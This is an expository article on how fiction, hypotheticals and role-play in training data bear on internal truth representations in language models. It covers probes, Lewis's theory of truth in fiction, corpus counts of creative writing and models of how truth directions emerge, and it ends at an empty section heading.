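# Fiction, hypotheticals and role-play in training text, and what language models learn about truth from them

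## Truth in a story, truth in the world, and how truth is looked for inside a model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. During training on enormous amounts of human writing, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. This produces a base model. Developers then use a second stage, post-training, to turn it into an assistant whose answers mostly keep to the facts.

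The first stage of training rewards models for imitating text whether or not it is correct, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A good predictor has to do well on both a dragon novel and a geology textbook. Much of what people write is true only within a frame, such as a story, a supposition, a game or an assumed role. World truth is whether a statement is true in the real world, and in-frame truth is whether it is true within the frame its text has set up. A model needs world truth to continue an encyclopedia article and in-frame truth to continue a novel. The question is whether training leaves a model with an internal marker for each, whether the two compete, and which one researchers detect when they look for "truth" inside the model.

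### Probes and truth directions

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model that is the main one studied in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, each list has 8,192 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. Researchers often use the point for a statement's last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.

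A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to such points without changing the model. The researcher collects several hundred statements marked true or false, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and looks for a flat boundary that separates the true statements from the false ones. If there is such a boundary, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, and most others in the field call the direction at right angles to it the truth direction. The crudest way to find one is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. A new statement is then scored by how far along that direction its point lies.

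The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones. Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, counting the true statements as the lies. On ordinary true and false statements it scored about 0.28, so it had picked up something related to truth, but with the sign reversed.

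A probe might create the pattern it reports rather than find it in the model. Bao and colleagues checked this by replacing the weights of a Llama model with random numbers. Their four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, against 1.0 with the trained weights. Probes might also pick up wording rather than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this on the data from Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study of truth directions, using a classifier given only the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier got 50% right on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is chance, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes had got 96% and 99% on two sizes of model. The 2026 paper also found that when the training statements said one number was larger than another and the test statements said "smaller", the words-only classifier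 got everything wrong and the probe on the smaller model got only 7% right.

So activations carry information, beyond wording, that separates true statements from false ones. A high score doesn't show what that information is, because any property that matches the labels would produce the same score. The labels also depend on how researchers treat fiction. Ying and colleagues go by the story and label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) goes by the world, and puts a sentence locating Bikini Bottom, the cartoon home of SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean into a separate class, neither true nor false. Both choices are defensible, but a probe will reflect whichever one was used to label its data.

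Some methods look for truth inside a model without using true/false labels. Burns and colleagues take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and complete it once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives a contrast pair in which exactly one member is true. A search algorithm then looks for a direction in the model's activations that consistently separates the two members of each pair, with a penalty for undecided answers. This approach is appealing for questions whose answers no human can check. But truth in a story and a character's beliefs also flip between "Yes" and "No". When several properties pass the same consistency test, the result may depend on their salience, meaning how strongly each one shows in the activations.

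### "In the story, p"

Sherlock Holmes never existed, but "Holmes lived in Baker Street" sounds right in a way that "Holmes was a cook in Paris" does not. In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposed that such sentences carry an unspoken prefix. We accept the first one because we take it to mean "in the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street", which is true of the real world even though the part after the comma is false.

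The text alone doesn't settle whether the longer sentence is true, because narrators can be unreliable and stories leave nearly everything out. Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but Holmes has one. Lewis explains truth in a story using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. He considers the worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact, and keeps the ones that differ least from ours. Roughly, whatever holds in all of those is true in the story.

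A modern science-fiction story might be about people who live inside the sun, shielded from the heat by machines. Even if the author never writes that the sun is a star, it is one in the story, because nothing in the plot requires changing that fact about our world. The fact that nobody lives inside the sun doesn't carry over, because the plot contradicts it. The number of inhabitants is odd in some of the closest worlds and even in others, so the question of which it is in the story has no answer, and it would be a mistake to keep looking for one.

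The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) recounts how this first analysis counts too much as true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then he also did in the Holmes stories. The analysis also implies that Holmes gets a case wrong. He solves one murder by working out that a snake climbed down a bell-rope, but the snake, as usually identified, could not have climbed a rope. Lewis therefore offered a second version, which starts from the beliefs openly shared in the author's community, whether or not they are true. This makes Holmes's solution correct, but it also makes God exist in every Victorian novel that doesn't mention religion, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

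The second analysis matters for language models because their training text comes from many communities. Ancient astronomers counted the sun among the planets. If one of them had written the sun story, "the sun is a planet" would be true in it on the second analysis and false on the first. Likewise, where common belief and fact differ, a model could learn to carry the common belief into a story.

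Stories can also contradict themselves. Watson's old wound is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, came to favour splitting such a fiction into consistent fragments and counting as true whatever holds in any of them. Each location is then true in the stories, but "both at once" is not. In-frame truth therefore differs from world truth, because a story can leave both halves of a contrast pair untrue, as with the unanswerable questions, and occasionally makes both true. In principle, a consistency test could use this difference to tell the two kinds of truth apart, but not on questions that a story settles cleanly, which are the ones experimenters naturally ask.

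### Suppositions and roles

Lewis remarks that a philosopher's example is "just a concise bit of fiction". *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* reports that the Latin *fictio* already covered supposing and hypothesizing as well as pretending. "Suppose people live inside the sun; how do they keep cool?" works much as the story does. The reader keeps everything about the sun that the supposition doesn't change and reasons from there.

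Suppositions and fiction differ mostly in how they are presented. A supposition is usually brief, opens with a word such as "suppose" or "assume", and ends with a conclusion. The conclusion often applies to the real world, where "if people lived inside the sun, they would need shielding" is true. A novel can run to a hundred thousand words without any reminder that none of it happened. A model that learns to handle one kind of frame well therefore won't necessarily handle the other.

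A role is marked even less, because the player speaks from inside it. Somebody playing a sun-dweller says "I live inside the sun" without first saying "in this game". Lewis discusses an Australian song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman whose boasts grow until he claims to be duke of everything. In the fiction Dave is lying, but within the story Dave tells, he really is a duke. Lewis admits that he cannot explain why the two layers stay separate, though listeners have no difficulty with it. A language model has only the text, and a sincere speaker and a performer can produce the same words, so only the surrounding context could distinguish them. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested a model after a story about a society inside the sun, accordingly treats explicit storytelling and conversational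 role-play as separate conditions.

### Four hypotheses

Suppose a model has processed the sun story, and a researcher then looks at its activations on another statement about the sun. The researcher might find any of at least four things there, depending on what the model learned in training.

(a) The model has one direction for truth, and it tracks truth in the world. The story changes which words are likely to come next, but "people live inside the sun" stays on the false side.

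(b) The model may have one direction that represents truth in whatever frame the text is using. In an encyclopedia or a quiz question without other context, that frame is the real world, so the direction represents real-world truth.

(c) Two separate directions, one for each kind of truth, both readable at the same moment.

(d) Ying and colleagues argue that some directions mark truth across many domains, others in a few, and others in just one.

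Each of the four has some basis. For (b), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, asked whether a probe's score for a hypothesis H reflects the probability of H alone or the probability of H given a preceding sentence Q. Scores generally did respond to Q, but they also shifted after sentences that had no bearing on H, so the probes did not track conditional reasoning cleanly. For (c), Schouten and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2024), whose probes could read off both what a story's main character believes and what is actually the case in the story. Both perspectives are inside the story, so the result is suggestive at best about how truth in the story relates to truth in the world. The range in (d) covers subject matter (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction, ethics), and extending it to frames is a further step. On the most natural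 extension, the general directions would follow in-frame truth in any frame, and some specific ones would respond only to real-world facts.

Four statements are enough to show where the hypotheses' predictions differ. The last four columns show which side each statement should fall on after the model has processed the story.

| Statement | In the world | In the story | (a) World truth | (b) Current frame | (c) Two directions | (d) A range |
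|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sun is a star | true | true | true | true | true on both | true |
| The sun is a planet | false | false | false | false | false on both | false |
| People live inside the sun | false | true | false | true | world: false; story: true | depends on the direction |
| Nobody lives inside the sun | true | false | true | false | world: true; story: false | depends on the direction |

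Hypotheses (a) and (b) agree on the first two rows, so no amount of data of that kind will separate them. Bare statements with no story in front, which most truth probes are trained on, won't separate them either, because both hypotheses predict a perfect AUROC on statements about cities and chemical elements. Only the last two rows tell them apart. These rows are conflict cases, statements whose world truth and in-frame truth differ.

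Even in conflict cases, a direction that only marked agreement with the preceding text would look just like (b), because the story states that people live inside the sun. One possible control, modeled on Holmes's liver, is the statement "Somebody inside the sun has a liver", which is true in the story and false in the world but never stated in the story. A probe that classifies it as true is detecting more than repetition. A probe that fails may do so only because the statement has to be inferred, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds truth directions reliable mainly where a model recalls facts, and unreliable where it has to compute intermediate results.

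Negation is another problem, because one of the two conflict cases contains "nobody". According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that probes fitted to affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth takes up two dimensions, one of which is related to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The problem seems to shrink in more capable models. Bao and colleagues found that probes fitted to affirmative statements worked on negated ones for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although they counted any score above 0.5 as success. A careful experiment would also include "the sun is lifeless", which is phrased affirmatively.

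A different mechanism would produce the same two readings as hypothesis (c). Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" and traced how the models keep the two answers separate. They found one shared slot for the colour, with no tag for belief or reality, and a separate mechanism at the question that selects which frame to read out. If stories work this way, a researcher could recover both the world's answer and the story's answer from a model that has no second truth direction.

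Hypothesis (d) is the hardest to refute. It allows for directions of every degree of generality, so almost any result on the conflict cases will fit one of them unless its defenders say beforehand which direction a given probe should find. But if probes fitted to very different material all gave the same result on the conflict cases, (a) or (b) would be the better explanation. Intermediate results support (d), or at least count against the pure forms of (a) and (b). *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports one such result, in which a persona shifts a model's internal truth representations only part of the way.

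## Corpus counts: how much training text is fiction, supposition or role-play

People who worry about in-frame truth assume that language models train on a lot of framed text. In the best count so far, stories, poems and song lyrics together make up about 2% of web text. That count classifies whole pages, and a supposition often takes up a single sentence, so the full share of framed text must be higher, though nobody has measured by how much.

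### Stories on the web

Most training text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away unsorted. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages into 24 topics, for what a page is about, and 24 formats, for what kind of writing it is. Labelling a whole corpus with a large model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, would have cost too much, so they trained small classifiers, first on a million labels from a cheaper Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. The classifiers labelled the 200 billion tokens left from a 1.6-trillion-token crawl after cleaning and the removal of duplicates.

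The format closest to fiction is Creative Writing, which covers short stories, chapters from novels, poems and song lyrics. It makes up 1.9% of the tokens, or about 3.8 billion, which is very roughly the length of 30,000 novels. Personal blogs, by comparison, make up 22.9%.

The three topics that also look relevant, Literature (4.9%), Games (3.0%) and Entertainment (8.1%), are mostly pages about works and pastimes. Literature includes criticism, linguistics and philosophy, Games includes gambling, and Entertainment includes celebrities and nightlife. A story itself goes under whatever topic it is about. For example, the labelling instructions put a book excerpt about a first date under Social Life. Every page has both a topic and a format, so a short story about a chess player counts once in each scheme, and the percentages can't simply be added. Creative Writing and the three topics together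 cover between 16.0% and 17.9% of the tokens, and most of that isn't fiction.

Pages about fiction are hard to classify. A review of the Holmes stories may say in one sentence that Conan Doyle trained as a doctor, which is true in the world, and in the next that Holmes lived in Baker Street, without adding "in the stories". So the 16% mixes ordinary facts with some statements that are true only in a story but aren't marked that way, and no one has worked out the proportion.

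The 1.9% figure is also uncertain. The format classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8% of pages, but Wettig and colleagues checked this only on the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. For the format it handled worst, agreement was 80.5%. Creative Writing is such a small category that if the classifier wrongly put 1% of all other text there, that text would make up about half of it. Stories that the classifier missed would make the figure too low.

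### How filters change the share

Developers usually score the pages of such a corpus for quality and train only on the best. Wettig and colleagues applied two popular filters to their 200 billion tokens, keeping about 30 billion tokens of top-scoring pages. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them by resemblance to a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The researchers also calculated which mixture of topics and formats would best prepare a small model for two standard tests, MMLU (knowledge and problem solving) and HellaSwag (common sense).

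| Share of tokens (%) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | Mixture tuned for the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing (format) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Games (topic) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 3.7 |

The share of text classed as Creative Writing varies eighteenfold, from 0.3% to 5.4%, even though all of it comes from the same body of web pages. FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of Creative Writing but increases the share of Literature, presumably because an essay about a novel looks more educational than the novel itself.

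The two filters leave shares of fiction that differ fourfold, but the models trained on the filtered text perform about equally well, averaging 54.2% and 55.1% over nine tests, against 51.6% without filtering. A model's test scores are therefore a poor guide to how much fiction it was trained on. Researchers could start from existing datasets to compare models with different exposure to fiction, but the datasets also differ in other kinds of text. FineWeb-Edu, for instance, contains more than twice as much encyclopedia-style writing as DCLM-fasttext (15.2% against 6.9%).

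### Narrative is not the same as fiction

A count by page misses stories told within other kinds of text. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) instead scores about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open training corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens. It scores them on twelve features of narrative, including how far a passage filters events through somebody's point of view, how much conflict it contains, how firmly it fixes the reader in a time and place, and how densely events follow one another. People rated 400 passages by hand, a large model rated 25,000 more, and small models trained on those ratings scored the rest. The resulting dataset is called NarraDolma.

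Reddit and Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, both scored high on point of view and conflict but low on specifying when events happen. Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern.

People tell true stories in the same way as invented ones, so a measure of narrative style does not show how much text is fiction. One of the extreme cases that Johnson and colleagues print is a newspaper's court report from Norwich, in which a doorman describes one woman punching another. Reddit users often recount their own lives, and they are mostly making claims about the world. A model that took a strong first-person viewpoint and a vague date as signs of fiction would misclassify many sincere posts. To tell framed text from unframed text, models would need better cues than narrative style.

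NarraDolma also gives no figure for how common narrative is. Three quarters of its passages came from a pool that an earlier classifier had rated as probably narrative, and Johnson and colleagues warn that absolute figures don't carry over to Dolma itself. Yet even in a sample chosen to be rich in stories, scores on the five features that concern characters cluster near the bottom of the scale, which means that most of these passages have hardly any character whose perceptions or feelings matter.

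### Books

Earlier open datasets such as the Pile combined books with other named sources. More recent ones, including FineWeb and DCLM, draw only on Common Crawl, so their novels come only from web pages and there is no separate share of books to report. Commercial developers mostly do not disclose their mixtures. They clearly value books. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) mentions that Meta reportedly considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster for its texts, but this does not show how much of the training text comes from books.

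Even when a recent training mixture reports its share of books, that share is a poor estimate of how much fiction it contains. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a special-purpose model trained on 54 billion tokens of historical text, 97.7% of which come from digitized books in Harvard's library. Those books span 20 topics, including science and law. An old chemistry textbook may well be wrong, but its errors differ from a novelist's inventions because its author was trying to describe the world. The corpus's smaller sources include scientific papers from the Royal Society and records of speech in a London criminal court.

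Johnson and colleagues sampled passages from Dolma with a target of 5% from Project Gutenberg, and 2% of their final passages came from it. They describe the targets as Dolma's own proportions, rescaled after they had left out several kinds of source, so Gutenberg's share of the full corpus must be below 5%. Gutenberg also includes plenty of history, travel and philosophy, so not all of that share is fiction.

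### Stories and role-play in chat logs

Logs of what people ask chatbots for give much higher figures, but high demand for stories doesn't make them common in training text. Gupta and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a word list to remove some obvious non-fiction, then had a model judge whether each remaining English conversation asked for fiction. The model found such requests in 34% of the full set of 573,453. The three researchers also judged 300 conversations by hand. By their judgments, 97% of the conversations that the model labelled as fiction were correctly labelled, and the model found 94% of the fiction conversations.

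Two percent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the conversations in that 34%, and one user asked for versions of the same time-travel story about a news editor in more than 30 conversations. Counting only one conversation per user lowers the share to 7.1%. The definition of fiction is also broad, covering anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts", which includes alternate histories and some what-if questions as well as role-play and erotica.

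Gupta and colleagues had first tried a keyword search for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene". It returned 35% of conversations, nearly the same total as their later method, but the two methods overlapped on only about half of them. The search missed stories that used none of the four words and included programmers' questions about scripts. This suggests that keyword search is an unreliable way to estimate how much of a training corpus is fiction.

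*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which sorts WildChat's Australian conversations into finer categories, classifies 8.48% of them as requests to write fiction. OpenAI's figures for ordinary ChatGPT accounts are far lower. In the year to June 2025, about 1.4% of messages asked for fiction, and 0.4% were games or role-play.

Role-play is much more common on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Programming and role-play make up a larger share of the use of open-weight models there, which anyone can download, than of closed ones, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), whose data run to April 2026. In the 100 trillion tokens covered by *State of AI* (2026), role-play made up about half of the tokens that open-weight models handled. Because this share is measured in tokens, an evening-long role-play counts for far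 more than a quick question.

Some of this text ends up in training data. Developers can train on conversations, WildChat is free to download, and people post the stories they like online. But developers also select and reweight their data, and there is no published figure for how much role-play remains. The percentages from chat logs are better evidence of how often a deployed model has to respond within a fictional or hypothetical frame than of how it learned to do so.

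### Frames that nobody has counted

No published count of training text covers suppositions, word problems, textbook examples, satire, or fan fiction that isn't labelled as such. Wettig and colleagues' scheme gives each page one format, so most of these are counted under other headings. A maths lesson about a girl with twelve apples is a Tutorial. Fan fiction in a forum thread could easily count as a Comment Section, and a spoof news report as a News Article. Film dialogue falls under the same heading as court transcripts.

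Johnson and colleagues used passages short enough to detect a supposition, but their definition of an event excludes hypothetical events. They also left out Dolma's mathematics, scientific papers, question-and-answer pages and instruction templates, which probably contain most of the word problems and many of the sentences that begin with "suppose".

A lot of text is also written without regard for truth but isn't framed as fiction, supposition or role-play. Product pages make up 11.5% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, and spam and short advertisements another 2.2%. A page claiming that a pillow cures insomnia presents this as a fact about the world, and there is no story in which it is true. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories don't capture factual errors. So the premise that much training text is written without regard for truth about the world may well be right about the web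 as a whole, even with stories at 2%. But sales talk gives a model no second set of facts to track, so it is weak support for the idea that models need a marker for in-frame truth.

For a proper count, somebody would have to decide for each sentence whether the writer is claiming it about the real world, what sets up the fictional or hypothetical frame if not, and whether the sentence contradicts the facts. This would probably be slow, since Johnson and colleagues spent several months calibrating their ratings for 400 passages. If Wettig and colleagues' figure is right, 400 random web passages would include about eight from creative writing, and quite possibly no satire.

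### Why share is a poor guide to influence

Even an exact figure for the share of framed text in a corpus wouldn't show how much that text affects what a model learns about truth. Stories keep the facts about our world that their plots don't change, so a model can learn real geography from a realistic novel.

Even the invented parts seldom contradict other text. "Anna put down her cup" is technically a conflict case, since there is no Anna, but no encyclopedia contradicts it. "People live inside the sun" conflicts with a great deal of other text, which implies that nobody could. If, for illustration, one in twenty sentences of creative writing clashed with known facts in this second way, the clashes would make up about 0.1% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, or 190 million tokens. Even that small share may matter, because training scores the model on every token.

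Repetition has the opposite effect. Reviews, quizzes, fan wikis and forum arguments repeat details from famous fiction. "Holmes lived in Baker Street" probably appears more often outside the Holmes stories than in them, mostly on pages that a count by format would classify as non-fiction.

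## Theory: what predicting framed text rewards

Training rewards better prediction, so how strongly stories affect a model depends on how much taking the frame into account improves its predictions.

### A sum over frames

Suppose that every document belongs to one frame, such as factual reporting or a particular story, and that no label tells the model which. Write x for a possible next token, f for a frame, and "context" for the text so far. The rules of probability then give

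P(x given context) = sum over f of P(f given context) × P(x given context and f)

P(f given context) is the probability that the document belongs to frame f, given the text so far. It is high when the frame is common and tends to produce text like this. P(x given context and f) is the probability of the token x if the document belongs to f. A good predictor in effect makes one forecast per frame and averages them, weighting each forecast by the probability of its frame.

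Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a formula of this kind, with a hidden "concept" in place of the frame, to explain how models pick up a task from examples. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the text "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish", because the examples point to a concept that links names to nationalities. They proved that if the concepts differ enough, adding examples makes all but the right one drop out of the sum. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training text perfectly, and it concerns only the output probabilities, which a network could produce without a separate component for the frame.

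Suppose that 2% of the documents containing the words "the moon is made of" are stories, and that "cheese" comes next in 90% of the stories and 1% of the other documents. A predictor that ignores the frame gives "cheese" a probability of 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 2.8%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the token that came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. When "cheese" comes next in a story, the loss is about 5.2 bits if the predictor ignores the frame and 0.15 bits if it knows the frame. Averaged over every document that contains the phrase, knowing the frame reduces the loss by only about 0.09 bits, because stories are rare.

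The model has to infer the frame from clues. If "once upon a time" is a hundred times as common in stories as elsewhere, the phrase raises the probability of a story from 2% to 67%, and the surprisal of "cheese" falls to about 0.7 bits. A second, independent clue of the same strength lowers it to 0.16 bits. "Cheese" is also a clue, since after "the moon is made of cheese", with no other clues, the probability of a story is 65%. But a model can use this clue only if it has learned that factual text rarely describes the moon that way, so inferring the frame takes knowledge of the world.

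### Storing the world once

The sum doesn't force a model to share knowledge between frames. The model could learn one set of facts for encyclopedias and a fresh set for each story, but this would be very wasteful. If 1,000 famous stories each rely on 10,000 ordinary facts and change 50 of them, learning every story whole takes 10 million entries. A model that already has the ordinary facts from other text needs only the 50,000 changes. With an unfamiliar story, the changes are in the context, so the model only needs to have learned how to apply them while leaving everything else alone. This is roughly the method in Lewis's first analysis of what is true in a story.

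Shared facts also make learning possible. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as having its own hidden rule for which token comes next. Without some assumption about these rules, training on many documents yields no faster learning than counting which token follows each short run of tokens. A model can learn about one story from another only because the two have something in common, mostly facts about the real world.

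The storage argument also assumes that training finds the most compact way to store things. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a related idea on small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In one experiment, the wrong answers followed a rule that required a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models favoured whatever takes less storage, the correct answers' share of the probability should have risen as the table grew. Instead, it fell from 55.6% with one constant to 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% with the larger tables. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give 50%. The experiment compared competing rules and had no frames that could share facts, so it doesn't refute the storage argument, but it is a reason to be cautious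 about inferring what a model learns from what would take the least storage.

A model with one shared store of facts doesn't have to label each sentence true or false. To continue a story about people who live inside the sun, it has to use a lot of knowledge about heat and light, but registering a falsehood each time the inhabitants come up does little to improve its predictions. Doing so is more useful on the first page, when a clash with known facts is evidence that the text is a story. The storage argument is therefore good evidence that a model still uses world knowledge in fiction, but weaker evidence that it keeps tracking what is true in the real world throughout the story.

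### What the output needs

A model's last layer has to produce probabilities for the next token, and in a story these depend on what is true in the story. If a story's moon is made of cheese, the next word after "The girl looked down and saw that she was standing on" should be "cheese". Whatever else the model computes in its earlier layers, its output has to favor the story's answer.

That still isn't a marker for truth, because the model can predict "cheese" from what the moon is made of in this story, without any signal meaning "true". Such a signal becomes useful when the text judges a statement, for example when a character answers "yes" or "no", or a detective rejects an alibi. Inside a story, these judgments mostly depend on what is true in the story. Such text therefore rewards a marker for in-frame truth, which in factual text would also track truth about the world.

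Facts about the real world may still help predict later parts of the text. The girl may wake up and find that she dreamed it all, or the page may end with a reader's comment about real moon rock. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) models next-token prediction using hidden yes-or-no concepts, some of which are settled by the text so far while others remain uncertain. "This is a story" and "the moon is rock" could be two such concepts, and a good predictor might benefit from representing both.

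In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models keep information they don't need to predict the next token. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on symbols produced by random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a running estimate of the hidden state, and the researchers could recover this estimate from the transformers' activations with a linear map. In one of the processes, many different estimates give the same prediction for the next symbol and different predictions only for later ones. The transformer still represented these estimates differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the ideal estimates closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The full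 pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, and it was missing from the last layer.

If language models work the same way, real-world truth could be decodable from a model's middle layers halfway through a story but not from the layers near its output. The theory predicts this only where real-world truth is relevant to later text. Most novels never return to the real world, so a model may be under little pressure to keep track of it while reading one.

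### How a truth direction can arise

These arguments don't show that training produces a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built an example small enough to trace how the training text produces one. They start from the conjecture that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

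They checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked how certain it was that each event happened. Of the events marked as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened, about 2.1% were in the second group. Two events from the same article were both in that group about twice as often as chance predicts. This is weak evidence that false statements cluster, because the labels describe whether events happened rather than whether sentences are true. "The police made no arrests" can be a true sentence about an event that did not happen.

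Each training text in their main experiment consists of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In a true text both attributes are right, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a false text both are random. Because the two attributes are right or wrong together, the first one shows what to expect of the second. When there are many possible attributes and a fraction ρ of the texts are true, a model that uses this clue saves

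H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second attribute. This comes to 1 bit if half the texts are true, about 0.08 bits at 99%, and about 0.01 bits at 99.9%. A truth direction emerged even at 99.9%, so a much smaller saving than the 0.09 bits in the moon example can be enough. On the other hand, the small model had almost nothing else to learn, whereas a language model has countless other ways to improve.

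The model has a single attention layer, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, followed by a normalization step that rescales the activations to a standard size. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true texts, training went through two phases. Within 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model memorized the right attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even in false texts. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model became less confident in false texts.

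Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified version whose attention weights all earlier tokens equally. For a subject, the model adds the matching attribute and subtracts the subject itself. For an attribute, it adds the matching subject and subtracts the attribute. "Capital of France, Paris" therefore contributes Paris minus capital of France, plus capital of France minus Paris, and these terms largely cancel. After "capital of France, Rome", all four terms are left over:

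Paris − capital of France + capital of Italy − Rome

The leftovers make the activations longer, so the normalization step shrinks them more. The model's forecast for the second attribute shrinks with everything else, which makes the model less confident, as it should be. Any component present in every text shrinks too, and a probe can use its size to separate true from false. If the component has size 1 and nothing else is left, it stays at 1. If leftovers of size 1 remain at right angles to it, the total length is √2 and the component shrinks to 0.71. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this model, without normalization, no linear boundary separates true from false at the first attribute.

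The two phases also appeared in slightly larger transformers trained on pairs of English sentences that were both true or both false. In Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations in one layer tended to raise that probability again.

They also followed Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, its recall of facts rose from 24% to 88%, while the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The phases overlapped much more than in the small model, and there was no sign that normalization created the separation. Large models seem to share the behaviour, but probably develop it in some other way.

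### Agreement with facts, or a run of falsehoods

It isn't clear whether the direction in the small model represents an attribute's agreement with a memorized fact or whether the text is one of the false ones. The two almost always go together in these training texts, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The cancellation depends on agreement, but training rewards better prediction of the next statement. The tests on Llama and Pythia don't settle the question either, because they made the whole preceding context true or false. Testing a true sentence in the middle of a run of false ones would be more informative, because a signal that tracks agreement should classify it as true, while one that tracks the run should still classify it as false.

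On either reading, "fact" means whatever the training text most often pairs with a subject. A popular myth could count as one.

Stories differ from the false texts in this experiment because their departures from fact are consistent with each other. When false attributes are random, a model that recognizes a false text can only spread its probability over the 512 possibilities, so its loss on each false attribute is still 9 bits. Suppose instead that the false texts follow a second fixed rule, as a well-known fictional world does. By the same algebra, knowing which kind of text it is again saves H(ρ) bits. A model that also learns the second rule avoids the 9-bit loss on every false attribute, which saves a further 0.09 bits per attribute on average if 1% of texts are false. Coherent fiction therefore rewards the model for switching to the story's own facts, as well as for recognizing that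 the text is unreliable.

If the two rules were equally common, nothing in such texts would show which one described the world. Krestnikov's main experiments come close to this. When the wrong answers contained random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave correct answers 59.0% of the probability, again against 50% for copying frequencies. When the wrong answers all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49.3% on answers of equal length. He also tested Wikipedia paragraphs in which he consistently replaced names, for instance turning every "France" into "Japan". Models trained on an even mix preferred the real paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. Models did favor correct answers over one consistent false rule, the one with a single constant that gave 55.6%, and he has no explanation for this.

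His texts gave no hint of which rule applied, so a roughly even split is what the sum over frames predicts. Real stories and factual texts are less evenly matched. Stories are a small minority, they usually carry signs of being stories, and each changes the facts in its own way, while factual texts mostly agree. These differences would have to be what makes truth about the world special, since coherence alone doesn't.

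### Models as simulators of speakers

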